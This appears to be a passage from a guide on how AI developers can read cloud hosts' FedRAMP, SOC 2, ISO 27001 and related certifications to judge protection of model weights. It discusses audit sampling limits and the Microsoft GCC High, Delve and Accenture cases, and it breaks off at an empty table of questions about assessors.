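FedRAMP publishes its certifications in an online directory, the Marketplace, which became much more informative during 2026. The buyer first needs to check which product holds the certification. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Marketplace Lists OnePlan Within Project Hosts’ Class D System* (2026) describes a case that illustrates a common mistake. OnePlan, which sells portfolio-management software, appears in the directory at Class D, but the certified service is GSS One Azure, a system run by another company, Project Hosts. The certification covers OnePlan's software when it runs inside that system, but the listing is not evidence about copies that run elsewhere.

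The buyer can next check the certification's status. According to FedRAMP's change log (2026), product pages now show whether a service is "in remediation", whether it is under a corrective action plan, and a history of events in its certification. If there was a corrective action in the past, the buyer should find out what went wrong, though it isn't necessarily a reason to reject the host.

Since November, the pages have also included a description of each certified service and the date it became available. The buyer can compare this list with the path the weights will take: the storage that holds the checkpoints, the key management service, the machines that train and run the model, the network that joins them, and any monitoring tools that can read their memory or logs. Each of these has to be in scope. If the storage service is certified but the managed training service isn't, each training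 job that loads the weights moves them into an uncertified service.

An entry for "virtual machines" doesn't show whether the assessor examined the hardware used for AI. The assessor may have examined ordinary servers and never looked at the newest AI machines, their bare-metal versions, or the high-speed network that links thousands of chips. The buyer should ask the host in writing which types of machine were in scope at the last assessment, which ones the assessor sampled, and which the host has added since.

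The regions a certification covers matter at least as much. Rev5 has typically led hosts to build a separate "gov cloud" for agencies, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. A developer's weights usually sit in commercial regions, where the host may employ different people under different rules. If a host holds Class D for its government regions only, the certification doesn't cover AI servers that hold a developer's weights in a commercial region, even if both regions run the same software. Some hosts have certified commercial regions too, so the buyer has to check the region by name.

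It may become harder to tell which parts of a service were assessed. Hosts have had to draw a boundary diagram showing every service and data flow. FedRAMP found these diagrams excessively complex, and its *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) says FedRAMP will stop requiring them once hosts move to a new method of defining scope. The buyer can still ask for a diagram, and should especially ask whether the assessed scope includes the management plane and the tools used by support staff. A tab added to the Marketplace in November lists the third-party resources within a service's scope, how the service uses each one, and whether FedRAMP has certified it.

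FedRAMP now expects encryption that meets FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic products, only for sensitive data, and it no longer assumes that all of a federal customer's data is sensitive. Hosts have to document where they use this encryption. A developer should check that the documentation covers traffic between the machines that share a model, since the weights cross that network too.

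### What a private customer may see

The listing is public, but hosts prepare the package behind it for government agencies. FedRAMP says Class C and D hosts typically give agencies information "that they would never share with private-sector customers". It also says commercial hosts rarely show those customers detailed monitoring data. This makes the certification much less useful to a developer, because the class mainly reflects how much information the host supplies, and the developer doesn't receive that information.

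A large customer can still negotiate for access. FedRAMP is moving packages out of its central repository and onto sites that hosts choose, so a private buyer should send its request to the host. Under a confidentiality agreement, the buyer could ask for the package overview, the Secure Configuration Guide, the latest Ongoing Certification Report, the list of accepted weaknesses, and the Security Decision Record's entries for the most important controls, including the values the host has set. In its March 2026 notice, FedRAMP also said it would require Class D hosts to keep separate material for each service, so a host that won't release the whole package might release the parts on storage and key management.

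If the host refuses, the buyer should record that it has seen only the listing. The listing shows that an agency and an assessor looked at the service, but not what they found. A service can be certified even if they weren't satisfied. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High even though the company couldn't fully explain how it protected sensitive data.

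### Defense Department Impact Levels 5 and 6

Some hosts also advertise Impact Level 5 or 6 (IL5 or IL6). These levels come from a separate scheme that the US Defense Department uses for its own cloud services and are unrelated to RAND's security levels. IL5 covers the more sensitive unclassified information and some national security systems. IL6 covers classified information up to Secret.

The Defense Department's Impact Levels 5 and 6 (IL5 and IL6) both build on FedRAMP's controls and add the department's own requirements. At IL5, the department has traditionally required its data to be on infrastructure physically separate from that of non-federal tenants. At IL6, the host needs facilities approved for classified work, a network separate from the public internet, and staff with security clearances.

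Like FedRAMP High, these levels are based on the sensitivity of the information, not the attacker's capability. But their extra requirements close or narrow several of the attack routes RAND lists. Ordinary tenants can't rent the hardware, so they can't exploit a cross-tenant flaw on it, and a foreign intelligence service has a harder time placing an agent among cleared staff. A private developer usually can't put its commercial work in these regions, but it can ask whether the host will provide the same separation and staff screening for the machines that hold its weights. A host that already runs an IL5 or IL6 region can't easily argue that this is technically impossible.

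## Reading SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar documents

A private developer rarely sees a host's full FedRAMP package, but most hosts will share a SOC 2 report once the developer signs a confidentiality agreement. The report is often the most detailed outside account of a host's security that a customer can get. The ISO 27001 certificate that usually comes with it contains far less detail.

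### An opinion on the host's own description

A licensed accounting firm writes a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report under the rules of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. The firm issues an opinion rather than a certificate, and there is no public register to check it against, as Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* points out.

The auditor measures the host against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers the security category, which has 33 criteria, and the host can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria are broad. Under one, a company should limit access to what people's jobs require, but the company decides how. Each criterion comes with "points of focus" that describe what a good control might cover. A company's controls don't have to address all of them, according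 to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

The host also makes most of the choices that shape the examination. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) shows that the Manchester hosting company described its own system, selected the criteria, stated its controls and identified the risks. The auditor then gave an opinion on whether the description was fair, the controls were well designed, and they worked well enough for ANS to keep its promises to customers.

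Those promises can be modest. In OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, which covers a piece of compliance software, the company promises to protect customers' confidential information with the same care it uses for its own. An auditor can conclude that OneTrust kept this promise without considering whether that care would stop a foreign intelligence service. The report covers only the promises OneTrust makes to customers in general. A developer that negotiates a special requirement, such as a limit on an OC4 operation's chance of success, therefore can't assume the host's next SOC 2 audit will test it.

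SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date, so a host could obtain one soon after writing its policies. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A developer should ask for Type II and check the dates. ANS's report for 2025 covers a full year, but its earlier report (ANS, 2023) covers only February to July.

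The report is also out of date by the time anyone reads it. The year covered by ANS's report ended on 31 July 2025, and the auditor signed it on 13 October. Hosts often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from management that nothing important has changed since the period ended.

Some hosts offer a SOC 3 report instead. AWS describes its SOC 3 as a public summary of its SOC 2. It includes the auditor's opinion, but SOC 3 reports leave out the detailed tests and results, so they can't replace a full SOC 2 report.

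### Going through the pages

ANS's report runs to 145 pages, and its layout is typical.

| Pages | Contents | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Management's statement | The exact name of the system, the period, any suppliers left out |
| 3–6 | The auditor's opinion | Any reservations; what the auditor did not examine; who may rely on the report |
| 7–16 | The system description | Services and sites; recent changes and incidents |
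| 17 | Controls left to the customer | Everything the developer has to do itself |
| 19–143 | Controls and tests | How the auditor tested each control, and every failure |
| 144–145 | The host's replies to failed tests | The cause of each failure and the date of the fix |

The opinion takes one of four forms. An unqualified opinion is clean, and a qualified opinion is clean except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the problems are serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge. Some tests can fail even when the opinion is clean. ANS's auditor found that the controls worked "in all material respects", which allows for failures the auditor considered too minor to change the opinion.

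The last paragraph of the opinion lists its intended readers. Both ANS's and OneTrust's auditors include prospective customers who know enough to understand the report. OneTrust's auditor, Schellman, states that no one else may rely on the report or gain any rights against the firm from it.

Next, the buyer should compare the system description with the path that the weights will take, as with a FedRAMP listing. OneTrust's report covers only one of its products. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announces reports that cover 188 services, but AWS adds new regions to the reports only at the next available review cycle. A developer that moves into a new region early may run its model there for months before any report covers the region.

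AI hardware needs a separate check. Auditors warn that a SOC 2 report's system description is written for a broad range of readers and may omit things an individual customer considers important. Those omissions could easily include how the host wipes a bare-metal server between tenants. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors of AI developers to collect SOC 2 and ISO reports and then confirm that these cover the environments where models train and run. It also has them verify that the developer signs its weights and checkpoints, which reveals tampering but does not prevent a thief from copying the files.

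The auditor's opinion depends on the page on customer controls. ANS's auditor concluded that the company's controls met their purpose provided that customers ran their own properly, and did not examine whether any customer did. A typical customer control is removing the accounts of employees who leave. The developer should assign each one to a named person, since nobody else will check it.

Suppliers create a similar gap. According to material published by the US Department of Labor (2022), the host's management can either include a supplier's relevant controls in the description (the inclusive method) or leave them out and state only what kinds of control the supplier should have (the carve-out method). ANS carved out Microsoft Azure, which it uses for cloud hosting, and its auditor evaluated none of Azure's controls. This is reasonable because Microsoft has its own auditors, but the buyer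 then also needs Microsoft's report.

A supplier carved out of one report may carve out its own suppliers in turn. Suppose a company runs a developer's model on machines from a neocloud, which keeps them in a rented data centre. The company's report carves out the neocloud, and the neocloud's report carves out the data centre. The developer could read a clean report on the company and learn nothing about the technicians who can touch the servers. The developer should collect all three reports and check that they cover overlapping periods and that each control a company expects of its supplier is listed and tested in the supplier's own report.

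Most of the useful evidence is in the tables of tests. Auditors can ask staff about a control, watch someone carry it out, inspect records, or repeat the control themselves. Asking is the weakest method. The wording in the tables also shows what the auditor was checking. If a host lists "an outside firm performs a penetration test every year" as a control, the auditor can confirm it by looking at the firm's report and its date. The control then counts as effective even if the testers took over the whole network, so the buyer needs the penetration test report itself.

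When a test fails, the auditor records an exception. One late access review may matter little, but if an exception concerns keys, administrator accounts or the separation of tenants, the buyer should ask the host what went wrong, whether anyone exploited the fault, and whether the host checked all the other cases or fixed only the ones the auditor found. The replies at the back of the report won't settle these questions, because the host writes them. ANS's auditor states that it did not apply its examination procedures to them.

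### The arithmetic of a clean sample

Auditors can't inspect every event in a year, so they check a sample, often 25 events. Suppose a host's engineers asked for temporary administrator rights 5,000 times during the year, and a colleague had to approve each request. The auditor picks 25 requests at random and finds an approval for every one.

If a fraction p of all requests had no approval, the chance of picking 25 good ones is (1 − p)²⁵. The largest p that the sample can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

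> (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%

A clean sample is thus compatible with more than 500 unapproved requests out of the 5,000. The true number is probably much lower, but the sample doesn't show that. If 100 requests (2%) had lacked approval, the auditor would still have had a 60% chance of seeing a clean sample.

The table gives the highest failure rate that other results leave open, at the same level of confidence.

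| Items checked | Failures found | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 25 | 1 | 17.6% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

This can be good enough for an auditor. The standard calls for "reasonable assurance", and the auditor relies on more than one control. If an attacker had to get past three controls, each failing independently 11.3% of the time, all three would fail together about once in 700 attempts. Sampling also has a long history in financial auditing, where a few small errors barely change a company's total sales.

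A single failure can be enough for a breach, even if the control nearly always works. If just one of the 5,000 requests went through without approval and gave an intruder the power to read the weights, the other 4,999 approvals are no help. The auditor's sample had a 0.5% chance of including that request. A patient attacker doesn't choose at random but looks for the team that skips approvals at night, and may find that the same engineer is responsible for all three supposedly independent controls.

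The gap is even larger when someone bypasses the approval process. The auditor draws the sample from a list of recorded requests, so an engineer who logs in with an old emergency key never appears on it. Auditors are supposed to check that the list is complete, and a buyer can ask how they did so. For the few controls that protect the weights directly, the buyer can also ask the host to check every administrator login against the approvals. Software can do this for 5,000 records in seconds, and any login without a matching approval needs an explanation.

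Sample sizes matter only if the auditor did the tests. The allegations against the compliance start-up Delve have raised doubts about whether that happened for some reports.

### ISO 27001 certifies a way of managing risk

ISO 27001 requires an organisation to build an information security management system, which means deciding what to protect, assessing the risks, choosing controls, checking whether they work and correcting what doesn't. The core requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. Annex A lists 93 reference controls, and the organisation selects among them in its Statement of Applicability, as Control Institute's *Audit Criteria* describes. The certifier's auditors look at samples of the controls in operation, but the customer usually receives a page or two with no test results, so the certificate supports much weaker conclusions than a Type II report.

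The scope statement is the most important sentence on it. A cloud company could truthfully show a certificate that reads:

> Information security management for customer support and account administration at the Dublin office, in accordance with Statement of Applicability version 4.

This scope does not cover the data centres, the AI servers or the engineers who run them. A useful scope would list the hosting service, the operation of its infrastructure and the sites that will hold the weights.

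The buyer should then ask for the version of the Statement of Applicability named on the certificate. In it, the host has to give a reason for every Annex A control it leaves out. For a host of model weights, leaving out controls on staff screening, data leakage prevention or network separation would be worrying. As with FedRAMP, an included control may still be weak. One host's "data leakage prevention" might cap the outgoing traffic of every machine, while another's might only scan staff email for credit card numbers.

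The standard also lets the host accept risks. Management sets its own criteria for tolerable risk, and the people responsible for each risk approve whatever risk remains after controls are applied. A host might record that a state could bribe a data-centre technician, judge this unlikely, decide that two-person access to the server halls would cost too much, and accept the risk. The certifier could find that the host had followed its process correctly, even though the process had made the weights no safer from a bribed technician.

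A developer can make some use of this process, because the standard requires the host to work out what its customers and other interested parties need from its security and to decide which of those needs the system will address. The developer can submit its requirement in writing and ask to see how the host dealt with it in its risk assessment. A host that refuses to show its whole risk register may still share the entries on tenant separation, insiders and the theft of stored keys.

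ISO writes the standard, but certification companies issue the certificates. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, can check that a certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so an unaccredited certifier can sell certificates that look much the same. The buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark on the certificate, confirm on that body's website that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO 27001, and ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid.

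A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier first reviews the documents and then audits the system in operation. After that, it does a shorter surveillance audit of part of the system at least once a year, and a full recertification before the three years are up. A host may therefore have gone more than a year without anyone outside the company checking a given control. The latest surveillance report shows which parts the certifier checked and what faults ("nonconformities") it found. The certifier can leave a certificate in place while the host works on minor ones.

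### Other documents a host may offer

Large hosts can produce dozens of further certificates. Many reuse the same evidence, so a long list adds less than it seems to. The main ones are:

| Document | What the examination covers | Who examines | Does it specify the attacker's strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27017 | Cloud controls added to an ISO 27001 system | Certification company | No |
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages its development and use of AI | Certification company | No |
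| CSA STAR | Controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's cloud list | Level 1: the host itself. Level 2: an auditor or certifier | No |
| C5 (Germany) | A cloud service's controls, on one date or over a period | Auditor | No |
| SecNumCloud (France) | A cloud service, including its exposure to non-European law | Approved evaluator; the state cybersecurity agency decides | No, but it addresses legal demands by foreign governments |
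| Common Criteria | One version of a product, such as a chip or operating system | Licensed laboratory; a certification body confirms | Yes |

A host with an ISO 42001 certificate has a system for managing AI responsibly, which might deal with biased outputs or poor training data. The certificate is not evidence that the host can keep a customer's weights secret.

C5 has changed the most recently. BSI, the German cybersecurity agency that publishes it, describes C5 as a set of minimum requirements in *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue*. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) records that the agency released C5:2026 on 7 April 2026 to replace the 2020 version. KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026) lists containers, confidential computing, supply chains and quantum-resistant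 encryption among the main changes. All four are relevant to the theft of model weights, so a report under the new version should be more useful to a developer. But KPMG notes that the new criteria become binding only for assessment periods from 1 June 2027, although hosts may adopt them earlier. Until then, a buyer has to ask which version the auditor used.

As of August 2026, SOC 2 still used its 2017 criteria, with points of focus from 2022, according to Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026). The 2022 revision did not change the criteria (EY, 2022). In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of new criteria. Its new points of focus include AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning and prompt manipulation, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). These mostly concern how a company uses AI, and Umesh's list does not include the theft of model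 weights. Comments close on 15 January 2027, so developers have a few weeks to ask for weight theft to be added. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed.

The AICPA is also consulting on what a host's system description must contain (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It has also launched a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to Bramwell (2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), this certification covers the business risk of AI systems and agents, so it too covers something other than what a developer would ask a host about.

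### Certifications that specify an attacker

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, measures the attacker's strength. Laboratory staff look for weaknesses in the product and try to exploit them, then score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. In the general scoring table, an attack gets 4 points for time if it takes between two weeks and a month, and 17 if between five and six months. It gets 6 points if it needs an expert, and 8 if it needs experts in several fields.

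The vulnerability analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. To pass the highest, a product must have no exploitable weakness that scores below 25. At AVA_VAN.3 the threshold is 14. The scores make it possible to compare a certificate with RAND's grades, at least roughly:

- A weakness that one expert could find and exploit in three months, with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, scores 10 + 6 = 16. A product can contain it and pass AVA_VAN.3. An OC3 group has ten experienced people and several months.
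- A weakness that takes experts in several fields six months, under the same conditions, scores 17 + 8 = 25. A product can contain it and pass AVA_VAN.5. An OC4 operation has 100 people and a year.

Even the strictest level therefore covers less than RAND expects from a leading state-sponsored group. It is still far better evidence than a control list, because skilled people tried to break the product and measured how hard it was. Buyers should look for the AVA_VAN number as well as the better-known EAL grade, which summarises the whole evaluation. EAL4 normally includes only AVA_VAN.3, but some makers of key-storage hardware combine EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5.

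A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product under stated assumptions. These may include that the product is kept in a locked room and that its administrators are honest, and an attacker could use bribery to get around both. A developer can use Common Criteria to judge particular components, above all the hardware that stores the host's encryption keys, but it does not evaluate a cloud as a whole.

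The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 sets three assurance levels for European certificates. The second, "substantial", concerns attackers with limited skills and resources. The highest, "high", is meant to minimise the risk of "state-of-the-art cyberattacks carried out by actors with significant skills and resources", and evaluators must use penetration testing to assess resistance to skilled attackers. The Act doesn't specify either kind of attacker's budget, team size or available time. Under the EU's product scheme, which builds on Common Criteria, "high" starts at AVA_VAN.3, so a product at that level could still contain the three-month weakness above.

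The EU's cybersecurity agency drafted a certification scheme for cloud services in 2020, but member states spent years disputing whether it should exclude hosts subject to foreign law. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that C5:2026 contains a German interpretation of that scheme. A host may therefore describe its C5 report as aligned with the European rules. The buyer should ask which assurance level the host means, and whether anyone did the penetration testing required for the "high" level or only checked a list of controls.

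## Checking the assessors behind a certification

Most of a host's certifications are only as reliable as the outside firm that examined it, and the host usually chooses and pays that firm. If the firm misses a serious fault, the customers who trusted its report bear most of the loss.

### Who pays and who loses

An assessor that finds many faults makes things harder for its client, and the client can hire someone else next time. Because of this, even an honest assessor may accept an explanation it would otherwise have questioned, or describe a gap in milder words. The report's reader would prefer a stricter examination but has no contract with the assessor, and usually can't tell a strict examination from a lax one.

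An assessor can work for the same provider for years. Microsoft told ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, that it had hired the company Kratos to take it through its first FedRAMP and Defense Department authorisations and then to carry out the annual assessments. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, denies that being paid by the provider creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet their ethical and contractual duties. But according to ProPublica, FedRAMP encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports, which suggests that the payments do have some effect.

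Accreditation is the first of several things meant to offset the incentive. Oliver points out in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 auditors need a licence. FedRAMP can discipline or remove the assessors it recognises. Accreditation sets a minimum standard for the firm, but the accrediting body rarely sees the work behind a given report.

Accounting firms also review one another. Firms in AICPA's programme are reviewed every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a firm that starts cutting corners just after a review could issue hundreds of reports before the next one.

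An assessor can also be sued for careless work, but a developer that isn't among the report's intended readers may have no claim. Even if a developer has a good claim, its stolen model could be worth far more than the audit firm and its insurer can pay.

Fraud law covers deliberate lies. In 2021 the US Justice Department announced that it would use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their security. The Act lets the government recover money from those who defraud it, but a private developer can't use it to recover its own losses. The developer would first have to discover the lie, then sue for fraud or breach of contract.

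### How Microsoft's GCC High got its approval

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data, and it holds FedRAMP High. In March 2026 ProPublica published a history of its approval, based on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

The Justice Department went first. An assessor hired by Microsoft examined the product, the department did its own evaluation, and Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the product in early 2020. The application reached FedRAMP that April for what should have been a final check.

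FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and how Microsoft encrypts it along the way. Microsoft said it would be too hard to draw these for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the data is encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but former reviewers say they never got the detail they wanted, even for Exchange Online. They say Amazon and Google routinely provided it.

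Microsoft's own assessors had the same trouble. In 2020, Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, each privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get a full picture of GCC High. According to a former reviewer, they said it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP later decided that Kratos should be pushing Microsoft harder and put it on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation.

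In October 2023, a few months after Chinese hackers stole US officials' email from a cheaper Microsoft government service, FedRAMP ended the talks. Its interim director, Brian Conrad, wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, and still lacked the diagrams. Those 480 hours are about twelve weeks of work for one person. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, could spend roughly 180,000 hours looking for a way in. The assessors and the Justice Department also spent time on the product, but the comparison suggests how little a government reviewer can examine.

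Microsoft would have had to start again. At a meeting that December its representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should simply accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor. Rogers, whose department by then depended on the product, sat beside him and criticised FedRAMP's work. (Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says this had no connection with the review and that she stands by her department's evaluation.)

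FedRAMP approves the assessors, so Bergin had a point that it should raise any doubts about their work with them. But the assessors had privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't see enough, so accepting their official findings would have meant ignoring that warning.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in the summer of 2024. His team examined other evidence instead of the diagrams, but reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The team found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it and refusing would have disrupted their work. FedRAMP attached conditions to the approval and warned of unknown risks in a cover report.

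The favourable reviews from the assessor, the Justice Department and FedRAMP were far from independent, though a buyer who saw only the Marketplace listing would have counted three. Other agencies treated the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards, and their use of the product then became FedRAMP's reason to approve it. Several approvals are stronger evidence than one only if each reviewer could have refused approval and saw enough information to decide.

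### The engineers missing from the security plan

The Justice Department allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver. In 2025 its officials discovered that Microsoft was using engineers based in China to service sensitive cloud systems, including GCC High. A department employee said they learned this from ProPublica's reporting, not from Microsoft or FedRAMP.

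Microsoft acknowledged to ProPublica that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It called its arrangements for such work "tightly monitored" and has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

For a developer worried about state attackers, this omission matters more than the missing diagrams. An assessor starts from the host's description of its system, and if that description leaves out a group of people with access, the assessor may never test the controls on them. The developer can ask the host to list every country from which anyone, including contractors and support staff, can reach the management plane, and then ask the assessor whether it checked that list against login records.

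### Replies, and what has happened since

Microsoft stands by the product. It told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so hosts had to guess how much detail to include. It also said it never received the critical findings of 2024 and knew of no private contacts between its assessors and FedRAMP. In *Built on Trust*, the company's public response, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer adds that assessors audit the service every year and that high-level approvals commonly include a plan for fixing remaining faults. This is true of FedRAMP in general, but it doesn't answer the reviewers' complaint that they had seen only a small part of the product.

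Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would ever sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. It disagreed with the corrective action plan but gave some of its assessors more training. Coalfire declined to respond.

The GSA did not answer written questions about GCC High, but it said that, in general, an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding so that the host can fix it. It also said FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". But agencies often lack the staff to review a service thoroughly themselves, so they rely on the host's claims and on the assessor the host paid.

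When ProPublica published its account, there was no public sign of a fraud case against Microsoft or anyone else involved in the approval. Cuts had left FedRAMP with about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. It was still approving record numbers of services, and in November 2026 it told Will that more certifications under its faster 20x process were coming. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) sees the same dependence on assessors paid by the host as a warning for the government's purchases of AI.

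### The allegations against Delve

If the account of GCC High is right, the assessors couldn't see enough. Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, denies an accusation that the auditors did hardly any checking.

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and by its own count it grew to more than 1,700 customers. In December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of them that a Delve spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been open to the public. In March 2026 someone claiming to work for a former customer analysed the leaked files in an anonymous post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). Of the 494 SOC 2 reports DeepDelver counted, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. Similar numbers shared the same grammatical mistakes.

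Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents because none had been reported, and all left out the same word. All of them also stated that no customer had left and that no key staff or roles had changed significantly.

It is easier to believe that none of the 259 companies reported an incident than that none lost a customer. If each company had a 1% chance of reporting an incident during the three months that DeepDelver gives as the usual period, the chance that none did so would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. Losing a customer is much more common. If each company had only a 10% chance of that, and the companies were independent, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about one in 700 billion. So if DeepDelver's count is right, somebody almost certainly wrote the conclusion about customers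 without checking each company.

Delve's main defence is that it doesn't issue reports. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that its software gives customers a draft, then independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. It also says that auditors supply the templates, and that customers who adopt the same controls will naturally get similar wording. This reasonably explains identical lists of controls, but it explains identical test results less well, because those should depend on what the auditor found.

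Delve says, however, that the leaked files were drafts. If so, they can't by themselves show what auditors did afterwards. DeepDelver says that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its system, and that audit firms then signed such reports largely unchanged. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve marked security training as complete for employees who had done none. The dispute is mainly about whether these things happened, and the auditors' working papers would be the best evidence.

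Neither side is neutral. DeepDelver admits that the author's own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet about them to win business. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, says an attacker bought the product under false pretences, stole the data and used it for a smear campaign. Even if true, this has little bearing on whether the reports were accurate. In the same post, he apologised to customers and said Delve had fallen short of its own standards. He announced that it was removing some audit firms from its network, halting automation involved in audits, and offering free re-audits.

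The start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Chio noted in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that the allegations were still unproven on 21 May 2026. Chio runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2.

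The accounting profession has started to look for the same pattern beyond Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert in which the AICPA warned peer reviewers that a single SOC 2 file often isn't enough to reveal the problem. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, reviewers will probably pick several engagements, often about five, and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A firm whose work fails may have to change its quality controls or pay for outside reviews. That should improve later reports, but a buyer who relied on an earlier one may never learn that the firm's work failed.

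### The Accenture indictment

A host can deceive even an honest assessor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal grand jury charged a former senior manager at a government contractor with major government fraud, wire fraud and obstructing federal audits. The court papers don't name the contractor, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services.

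The platform's customers included the US Army, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the State Department, according to WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026). Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 the manager, who oversaw the platform's security assessments, hid its faults from outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations.

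She has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still awaiting trial. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself. In February 2026 she asked for a more detailed statement of the charges, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard argument on her request on 29 April.

In *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*, the law firm Foley reads the indictment as a sign that prosecutors will go beyond civil claims and charge individuals. The risk of being charged gives a host's managers a stronger personal reason to be truthful. It may do less to change assessors' behaviour, since the assessors in this case are the ones who were allegedly misled.

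### How far these cases apply to large hosts

Delve's customers included many start-ups that needed a report quickly to win their first large contracts. Wholesale invention of test results would be harder to hide at a large cloud, which has used its auditors for years and has experienced customers who read the reports. An established audit firm also has more to lose from a scandal. A buyer should worry more about copied reports from a new neocloud or from the small suppliers that a large host leaves out of its own report.

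Size creates other problems, though. A large host is a valuable client, and its systems may be too complex for any assessor to cover in the time available. GCC High shows how hard it can be to refuse approval once important customers depend on a product. A developer could face the same difficulty if it moves its training to a host before it finishes vetting that host.

Not every large host necessarily behaves as Microsoft reportedly did. If the former reviewers are right about Amazon and Google, hosts of similar size can document their encryption in the detail FedRAMP wanted. But the GCC High review was not the only weak one. ProPublica reports that around 2020 the Government Accountability Office found some agency reviews were poor, and that FedRAMP approved many of those packages despite missing details. These cases became public through a leak, news reporting and a prosecution, so they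 can't show how common bad assessments are.

### Questions to ask about an assessor

*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research company IANS, recommends asking about an auditor's accreditation, business ties and number of clients, and confirming that the auditor designed its own tests. The GCC High and Accenture cases suggest further questions.

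| Question | Good sign | Reason to look further |
|---|---|---|
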